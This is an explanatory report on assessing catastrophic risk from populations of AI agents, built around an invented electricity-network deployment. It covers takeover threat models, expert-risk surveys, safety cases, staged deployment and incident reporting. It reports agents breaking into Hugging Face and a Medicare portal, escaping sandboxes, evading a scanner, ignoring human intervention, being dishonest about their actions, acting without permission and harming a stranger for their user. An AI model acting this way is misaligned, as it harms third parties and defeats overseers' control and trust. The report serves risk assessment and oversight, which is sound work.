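|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | works in narrow fields | an OpenAI model found a training method that others in a contest built on | a model raising its own general ability without human direction |
| Strategizing | poor at basic planning | tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours; agents directing hundreds of others | a reliable understanding of the situation |
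| Social manipulation | promising, but limited by fabrication | agents invented people to press a volunteer, who refused | lasting influence over whole institutions |
| Hacking | a tool for human hackers | agents broke into a company on their own initiative | lasting success against active defenders |
| Technology research | a tool for human scientists | ordinary scientific questions can draw restricted expertise out of models | building new physical technology without people |
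| Economic productivity | promising, but with doubtful business models | agents run shops and pay suppliers | an economy that needs no human labour |
| Dangerous goals | unclear | agents break rules to finish tasks, and some ignore human intervention | an aim to take control of the world |

The gap has narrowed most in hacking and strategizing. Baum thought there was a large step between models that help hackers and models that carry out an operation for their own ends. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took that step, although their goal was only to pass a test. They also spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist, which shows a remaining weakness in strategizing. A group that misreads its situation so badly would struggle to outwit governments, but its attempts could still damage a power network.

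Evidence about goals is harder to interpret. Tong and colleagues report that models fixed on a goal may disregard commands from humans trying to intervene, that models use deception spontaneously in strategic games, and that power-seeking rises disproportionately as models gain autonomy. These results come from constructed tests, and a model that ignores an interruption to finish a task doesn't necessarily want power for its own sake. But takeover doesn't require that motive, since in Baum's account catastrophe could be a by-product of some other goal.

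Baum left the detailed study of systems that include language models for later work, but noted that some already combined a model with planning software or chemistry tools. He suggested that such combinations might be the most likely route to takeover, because each part could supply what another lacked. Agents in a population could do the same for each other, so an assessor should look for the seven characteristics in the whole population and its tools, as well as in each model.

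Baum's 2024 conclusion should be replaced under his own standard. He recommended monitoring the characteristics for warning signs and considering stronger measures if they changed significantly, and several have. The evidence still doesn't support a numerical estimate of takeover risk, because economic independence and physical technology remain large obstacles and nobody knows how much of either a takeover would require.

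### Is catastrophe plausible?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue, in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, that agents built on language models are safer than the AI systems people used to fear because they store their goals, beliefs and plans as readable text. A person can state a goal in ordinary words instead of translating it into a numerical reward, which an AI system might satisfy in some unintended way. The agent then works from that written goal instead of one it has inferred from training examples. People can also inspect the agent's beliefs and plans by reading them.

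OpenAI's experience partly supports this, since the model that evaded a security scanner stated its purpose in its written reasoning. But text protects people only if someone reads it in time, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote to one another for days before anyone stopped them. Agents can also stop following a written goal if a summary omits part of it or an outsider inserts a new instruction.

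More fundamentally, the written goal isn't the only thing steering the agent. The underlying model has tendencies from its training, and developers who reward it for finishing tasks can bring back the problem of a badly chosen reward. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right that readable plans are an advantage over a wholly opaque AI system. Their conclusion would be stronger if the text reliably showed why an agent acted and agents' goals stayed fixed over long deployments.

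Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades, as organisations learned to use them. They reject the view of AI as a separate species that people must contain. In their view, an AI system would have to prove reliable in less important work before anyone gave it control of something critical. People also have many ways to limit a system without perfecting its goals, such as restricted permissions, audits and automatic shut-offs.

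This is a good account of what a careful electricity company would do, and the outage limit is one such control. The prediction that organisations will behave this way is weaker. In the 2026 break-ins, developers had misconfigured the barriers, so agents reached outsiders during tests, before anyone had decided to trust them with important work. The contractor in this case also wants to give control of switchgear to agents with little track record. It can't skip a precaution on the grounds that its industry is generally cautious, because the industry is cautious only if companies like this one take precautions.

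A third view, that groups of agents could soon take control, appears in comments from some members of the expert panel in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). One member worries less about a single superior AI than about many systems that coordinate faster than people can oversee. Another expects society to depend so heavily on millions of agents that nobody will be able to turn them off to find out what has gone wrong. Others are less alarmed. One sees interaction between agents as a catalyst for other risks, which ordinary controls can reduce. Another expects many narrow agents, each managing something like a power grid, to cause many smaller harms.

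The Hugging Face attack supports the claim about coordination but not the claim that people can't turn agents off, since people regained control. They could do so because nobody depended on the agents' work. The electricity network's contractor can measure its own dependence by switching off all 10,000 agents for a week in summer and checking whether its staff can still schedule repairs. If the staff manage it in the first year but not in the third, the pessimists' argument has become stronger, even if no agent has misbehaved.

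### What 272 experts estimated

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

The panel considered 24 kinds of AI risk, with each member rating severity only in areas where they claimed expertise. For each risk, members divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* shows how these points become a score. If the average division from the lowest level to the highest is 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5, the expected severity is

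0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

Members did this for two scenarios: business as usual, in which organisations add no further measures against AI risks, and pragmatic mitigations, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, far above thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

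The estimated probability of catastrophe from multi-agent risk, which included conflict, collusion and cascading failures, stayed above 5% even with mitigations. The study's closest category to loss of control was AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, for which mitigations lowered the probability by 8 percentage points to 9%. The highest probability under business as usual was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

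These numbers are alarming, and Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk-management frameworks would treat 10% over five years as intolerable. But they describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. The 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around the highest figure measures how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far experts as a group might be from the truth. Like copies of one model, experts who read the same papers can share a mistake, and the Delphi rounds also let them influence one another.

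Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues point out that those tournaments asked about events causing around 800 million deaths instead of one million. Nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the different death thresholds and how much from who was asked. Specialists who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Earlier research also found that domain experts often give extreme events higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts do.

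The threshold also covers very different harms. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* highlights the study's 17% chance of catastrophe from environmental harm, which falls only to 12% with mitigations. That is higher than the 9% for misaligned AI. A member who expects data centres to cause $100 billion in losses and one who fears the collapse of ecosystems across a continent would both put points on "catastrophic", and the average doesn't show which harm they expected.

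The ratings can't simply be combined into one overall probability either. If each of the 24 risks had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe with mitigations, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71%. If the risks all came from the same underlying events, the combined chance could be as low as the highest single rating, about 12%. Saeri and colleagues warn that the risks are probably correlated and that they didn't assess the combined probability.

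Baum's more basic objection is that some subjects may have no experts. Engineers can check their estimates of how often a pump fails against thousands of pumps, but nobody has had that kind of feedback on catastrophes caused by populations of agents. Expert opinion also becomes outdated quickly. The panel finished before the break-ins of 2026, and one member had thought it conservative to expect models to complete 40- to 80-hour programming tasks reliably by 2030. Only months later, METR found that models could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time.

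Surveys can still help an assessor decide what to investigate. The *Expert Survey* (2025) ranked AI safety and security research by importance multiplied by tractability, and work on multi-agent interactions consistently ranked highly. That is a reason to study groups of agents, but it doesn't show that they are likely to cause a catastrophe. For the electricity network, the panel's written reasons are more useful than its percentages because they can suggest tests. If a panelist fears a loss of control, for example, the contractor can test whether staff can manage without the agents.

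### Reporting the result

A single risk estimate for the whole system would not show which parts come from tests and which from guesses. A better report gives a range for each pathway, the assumption that most affects that range, and what is still unknown. All the figures here are invented.

| Pathway to catastrophe | Range | Assumption that moves it most | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a wrong forecast black out a city | 5 in 100,000 to 5 in 1,000 a year | the share of barrier failures with a common cause | how staff respond in a real emergency |
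| A faulty update makes robots energise occupied lines | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 a year | whether the interlocks share software with the robots | how often crews are on enough lines at once |
| A thief with a login orders outages | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5 for each determined attempt | whether anyone can change the outage limit over the network | how often anyone will try |
| Agents work together to get around the limit | no figure | whether the group's combined reach includes the limit | how often such groups form in ordinary work |

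The range in the first row comes from the test with 100 missed requests. Doubling the number of starting events would double the rate, but raising β from 1% to 10% would multiply it by ten, so further testing should measure β first. The average rate would be misleading. If β is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%, the average is about 2 in 1,000 a year, and 90% of that comes from the 10% value.

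The assessor can add the first two rows because both give a yearly rate, and their upper ends add up to 6 in 1,000 a year. The theft row must stay separate until someone can estimate how often attacks will happen. "No figure" in the last row doesn't mean the risk is zero. A made-up number there would look as well founded as the tested ones, so the assessor should describe the pathway and say which barrier would stop it.

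The report should estimate the chance that it has missed a pathway to catastrophe. If the assessor puts this chance at 5%, and guesses that such a pathway would cause a catastrophe once in 100 years, the overall risk rises by 5 in 10,000 a year. That is ten times the low end of the first row, so the report could not justify an overall estimate of 5 in 100,000 a year even if every test had gone well. The report should also date the estimate and list the exact versions of the model, tools and permissions it covers, because an upgrade that affects both the agents and their monitors could suddenly change β.

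## Deciding on deployment when the system is untested

The top of the assessor's range for the winter blackout is a hundred times the bottom, and one pathway has no figure. More testing will narrow the range, but the contractor has to decide long before anyone knows the true rate. The contractor needs a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and the common rules lead to different decisions.

### Four decision rules

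The strictest rule is not to deploy the system until someone has shown that it is safe. This rule requires the company that profits from the agents to supply the evidence, and it protects people in the city who never agreed to an experiment. Developers apply versions of it to their own models. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a system with what it calls High capability. OpenAI has since begun to revise the framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

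If only an operating record can show that a system is safe, this rule forbids every deployment, because the contractor would need about 3,000 years of operation without a catastrophe. Waiting can also harm people, because if human schedulers fall behind on repairs, old equipment fails and people lose power.

The opposite rule is to deploy a system unless someone has shown that it is dangerous. This suits an agent that only writes suggestions, because its mistakes are small and easy to undo, and users will find faults that testers missed. But for an agent operating on the electricity network, the first proof of danger could be a catastrophe. The rule also depends on evidence of danger, most of which is held by the company that wants to deploy the system.

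A third approach is to choose the option that does tolerably well across the whole plausible range of catastrophe rates. Suppose full deployment saves $40 million a year and limited deployment saves $25 million. The limited version adds the independent device that measures the load on the remaining lines, which cuts the risk to a hundredth of what it is under full deployment. A catastrophe costs $10 billion, including a monetary value for the deaths. The table gives the average yearly result in millions of dollars. Regret is the gap between an option's result and the best result the contractor could have had if it had known the true rate.

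| Option | If the rate is 5 in 100,000 a year | If the rate is 5 in 1,000 a year | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep human schedulers only | 0 | 0 | 39.5 |
| Limited deployment | 25.0 | 24.5 | 14.5 |
| Full deployment | 39.5 | −10 | 34.5 |

Limited deployment has the smallest worst-case regret, and the contractor doesn't need to estimate how likely each rate is to see this. Full deployment has the better average only if the chance of the high rate is below about 30%. The result depends on the price assigned to a catastrophe. At $2 billion, full deployment would do best in both columns, so someone other than the contractor should set that price.

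The remaining rule is to compare the value of more information with the cost of getting it. Suppose the contractor gives the high rate a 20% chance. Full deployment is worth $29.6 million a year on average, and limited deployment $24.9 million. A test that revealed the true rate would let the contractor choose the better option in each case, raising the average to $36.5 million, so the information is worth up to $6.9 million a year. If the test takes three months, the delay costs $7.4 million if no agents run in the meantime, but only $1.2 million if the limited version does. A real test would leave some doubt and so be worth less, but the comparison still favours starting small and testing the barriers for shared weaknesses.

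### How irreversibility shifts the balance

Comparing average losses ignores whether a mistake can be corrected later. If a contractor starts with limited deployment and later learns that the rate was low, it has given up $14.5 million a year but can still expand. If it starts with full deployment and the rate is high, it runs a 1 in 200 chance each year of a blackout that no later decision can undo. Paying $14.5 million a year to keep the choice open is worthwhile if the contractor expects to learn something that could change its mind.

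OpenAI's 2025 framework reflects the same concern, since one of its criteria for tracking a danger is that the harm would be instantaneous or irremediable. In a dispute about training, the security researcher Sean Heelan objected that OpenAI treats its training as something that must go ahead with as few incidents as possible. He argued that it should instead guarantee not to interfere with anyone else's systems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, replied that some expected damage is acceptable if it stays well within what OpenAI could pay, and if OpenAI does pay. He thinks the answer may be very different if the damage has no limit. His condition can be met for a corrupted database but not for an accident that kills 60 people, because payment can't undo the deaths.

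Deployment can also become irreversible without a disaster. If the contractor dismisses its human schedulers in the first year, it can't go back to human scheduling in the third, even with clear evidence that the agents are unsafe. The savings in the table should therefore exclude the wages of the schedulers it would need to keep to be able to switch back.

### A safety case for the electricity network

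A safety case can show that a system is safe without thousands of years of operation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes it as a report that argues step by step, from evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds that the argument must be defensible. In practice, someone outside the project should try to refute it.

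*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that a system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The contractor in this invented example has little evidence that its agents are trustworthy, especially in large groups. Its best case relies on limited reach and physical controls, and must hold even if every agent sends the most harmful command it can.

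| Part of the case | What the contractor writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | the agents and robots will cause a catastrophe less than once in 1,000 years |
| Setting | this network; 10,000 agents; 200 robots; two people to a crew; named versions of the model, tools and permissions |
| Argument | no command from an agent can get past the outage limit, the load device and the physical locks often enough to break the claim |
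| Evidence | tests of each barrier, calculations of power flow, and a search by outside testers for any route from the agents to a barrier |
| What would defeat it | any finding that an agent can change a barrier, that the barriers fail together, or that the setting has changed |

The argument about blackouts starts with the outage limit, a small program on a separate machine. After 30,000 successful tests, engineers can assume that it lets through at most one forbidden combination in 10,000. The program locks after ten forbidden requests in a year, so agents can't keep trying until one passes. The load device stops 99 of every 100 dangerous outages that get past the limit. If a tenth of the limit's failures also disabled the device, the rate of dangerous outages that get past both would be at most about 1.1 in 10,000 a year.

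For the robots, an interlock on each switch blocks any movement that would energise a line while a crew's padlock is on it. A separately wired selector in the control room, which a person turns by hand, unlocks the switches at no more than 20 robot sites at once. If every interlock failed on the same day, the robots could therefore electrocute at most 40 people, two on each line. That would be a terrible accident, and the contractor needs a separate case for it, but it is below the threshold of 50.

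The selector also unlocks at most two sites in any district. In a district of 40 lines, the worst case is therefore six lines out at once: three approved outages, two lines opened by robots and one lost to the weather. A computer can check all 3.8 million combinations of six lines for an overload.

The assessor allows 5 in 10,000 a year for missed pathways, which is half the claimed limit of 10 in 10,000. Adding the blackout figure brings the total to about 6 in 10,000, which leaves a margin of about 4 in 10,000 for everything else.

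Small changes could invalidate this case even if the agents stay the same. If crews grew from two people to three, 20 lines would put 60 people at risk. If an engineer connected the selector to the network to avoid a trip, the agents might be able to reach it. If the contractor restored the agents' shell access, the search for routes to the barriers would have to start again. The staff who make such changes need to know which parts of the case they affect.

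### Safety cases for training at OpenAI

OpenAI has begun to use safety cases for a harder problem, because a frontier model in training has no fixed capabilities. On September 29, 2026, it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for how well it completes tasks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three groups of measures:

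- for alignment, developers check training tasks for ways to cheat, penalise models that exploit them, and block progress if a model recognises too often that it is in a test;
- for containment, they use earlier versions of the model to attack the sandbox and every service it can touch;
- for monitoring, they keep transcripts that nobody can alter, and use live alerts that call a person and pause the run automatically.

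The guidelines also call for written dissents and for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The guidelines don't cover deployment, so a contractor can't assume that a model that meets them is safe to connect to a substation.

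Mowshowitz considers the list far better than current practice but doubts that even all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is that a list of risks can omit the one that matters. He wants the board and technical staff, as well as senior managers, to have a veto. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a barrier stopped it. The contractor should do so too, for the same reason that it counts near misses.

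OpenAI has since gone further and introduced safety cases, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. In research, the company relies heavily on containment and trains its frontier models without live internet access. As models gain access to more systems, it relies more on their alignment. Copying that shift is something to be wary of here, because the contractor's physical barriers matter most when the agents have the most access.

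Outsiders are also starting to check the cases. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study or test AI models. Apollo will place six people inside the company for four months to examine, among other things, whether training rewarded covert subversion and whether monitors would detect it. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence from the published reports but can't suppress a finding for being unfavourable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that Altman had promised evaluators the same access as employees, which these agreements don't give.

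### Staged deployment

A sound safety case still contains estimates that only real operation can check. Staged deployment limits the harm if an estimate is wrong. This plan, which uses invented figures, follows the 90-day trial.

| Stage | Agents and permissions | Robots on live equipment | Evidence needed to go on | Trigger for going back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 propose outages; a dispatcher approves each | none | 90 days that include a cold spell; dispatchers catch 95% of planted dangerous requests | an agent tries to get around the outage limit |
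| 2 | 1,000 approve outages on lines that no customer depends on | 5, each with a person at the emergency stop | interlocks block 3,000 forbidden test commands | one interlock failure, or a false record that leads to an approved outage |
| 3 | 3,000 approve any outage within the limit, except in winter | 50 | interlocks block 30,000 test commands; staff run the network for a week without agents | two near misses with the same cause |
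| 4 | 10,000 approve outages within the limit all year | 200, with at most 20 sites unlocked | a yearly review of the whole safety case | any earlier trigger, or staff who can no longer manage without agents |

If the interlock passes every test command, the rule of three implies with 95% confidence that its chance of failure is at most 1 in 1,000 after stage 2 and 1 in 10,000 after stage 3. Each stage needs 60 days of testing if each robot receives ten test commands a day while no crew is near.

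The last step, from 3,000 agents to 10,000, is the riskiest because it increases the number of pairs elevenfold, from 4.5 million to 50 million. If 3,000 agents run for 90 days without a dangerous clash between two of them, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three clashes per 90 days. With 10,000 agents, that would become 33 per 90 days. The contractor should therefore add the last 7,000 agents a thousand at a time and wait several weeks after each addition.

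Some triggers should come from outside the project. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels. Level 0 means there are no signs of loss of control, level 1 means signs have appeared only in research, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. If researchers elsewhere find that the contractor's model gets around approval requirements, the contractor should stop expanding at level 1 rather than wait for level 2, because a single incident with switchgear may be the accident it is trying to prevent.

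The contractor must also be able to go back. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which several organisations share rules, and from open environments with no common authority. The contractor can stop its own agents but not any that its suppliers might start using to answer emails, so in the early stages its agents should exchange email only with people the contractor employs.

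Changing the model, the tools or the number of agents reopens the assessment. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows why evidence about one version of a model can't be assumed to hold for the next. In internal tests, it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken, and it more often acted without permission. OpenAI cancelled the release. If the contractor changes models, it should return to stage 1, although tests of the outage limit and the selector remain valid. Adding a tool requires a new reach table before any agent uses the tool, and adding agents requires new estimates of how errors spread and how the group behaves.

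### The pauses of 2026

A deployment stage that can be reversed is useful only if someone is willing to stop the deployment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that company policies set conditions for halting development or deployment when safeguards are insufficient. OpenAI halted work several times in 2026.

In August, after the attack on Hugging Face and signs that Astra might reach the company's Critical level in hacking, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule from this period under which staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The extra monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers.

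OpenAI began another pause after a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet on September 20. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reported that the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It restarted on October 1, after 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its research systems. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet through flaws that OpenAI then repaired. The company says it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity, which leaves open whether they could do so with more effort.

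OpenAI decided for itself when its condition was met. In October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The contractor should write down its conditions for restarting before any stop, and have someone outside the company confirm that it has met them.

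Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. It told TechCrunch that the decision was unrelated to safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

A company that pauses alone may lose ground to rivals. OpenAI gave this as a reason for common standards in late November, when it proposed that every developer demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). It wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. An agreement based on perplexity alone could therefore let a much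 more capable system through.

### Detecting and reporting incidents

OpenAI's monitoring is now much faster than it was in July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the September escape within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack, which the system's designers already knew about, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in. A central control can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. These response times would be short enough to cancel a planned outage but too long to stop a robot.

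Detection does little for the people affected if nobody tells them. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent with the task of researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from documents released to parliament:

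| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | the agent breaks in | |
| August 12 | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips | 29 |
| September 15 | the government confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 5 |

The flaw therefore stayed open for 88 days after an agent had used it. The government took only five of those days to fix it, including almost 36 hours before anyone read the email. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before reporting the breach. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's disclosure, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He concluded that "it is better to inform, even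 with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI reported a later breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

For the contractor, this means telephoning the control room as soon as anyone suspects that an agent has touched a barrier, and sending the regulator a written report within a day. The call and the report should each go to a named person who has to acknowledge it.

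Developers report only what they notice and choose to disclose. The AISI-funded Loss of Control Observatory collects cases from the public instead. Its researchers argue in *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) that laboratory tests can show behaviour that may never occur in real use and can't detect incidents as they happen. According to Eastern Eye, the Observatory counts a case if there is clear evidence of scheming or related behaviour. It recorded more than 300 cases in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June (OECD, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, 2026). In one case, a personal agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list to make room for its user.

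The count doesn't measure the rate of misbehaviour. Profile (2026) explains that the cases come from users' posts on X, so the total rises when more people use agents or when the news prompts them to post. The Hugging Face attack became public in July. People are also unlikely to post about a maintenance agent in a substation. The Observatory is more useful for learning which kinds of failure occur outside tests. Its experts want laboratories to be required to monitor and publish such incidents, and governments to have emergency powers to restrict dangerous services.

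METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations into why the worst ones happened. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access these researchers would need, including the ability to run the models involved, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without part of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. A full investigation could take months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. METR's own study of the Hugging Face attack was a narrower one, so it couldn't determine whether better training would have prevented the attack.

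### What frontier AI laws require

Most frontier AI laws apply to companies that train the largest models, so they regulate the contractor's supplier more than the contractor. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. It applies to the company's released models and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might get around oversight.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, comes closest to the concerns of this assessment. It treats a model's access to tools, including other AI systems, as a possible source of systemic risk. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise them if further training changes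 a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. The contractor has a similar rule for reopening an assessment, but a developer may not know that a customer has connected its model to 200 robots.

Deadlines for reporting serious incidents differ widely. The EU code, as published in 2025, allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. SB 53, as enacted, allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. OpenAI took 29 days in the Medicare case, longer than any of these deadlines, although SB 53 might not have applied to a breach that injured nobody. Australia is considering its own reporting duty.

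None of this authorises deployment. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework similar to Illinois's SB 315, which would replace state laws on the same risks. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that a federal agency would have to evaluate the most capable models and could recommend safeguards, but couldn't approve or block a release. The decision about the electricity network would still rest with the contractor and the energy regulator. Because developers report incidents to governments under these laws, the contractor should also require its supplier, by contract, to disclose every change to the model and every serious incident involving it elsewhere.
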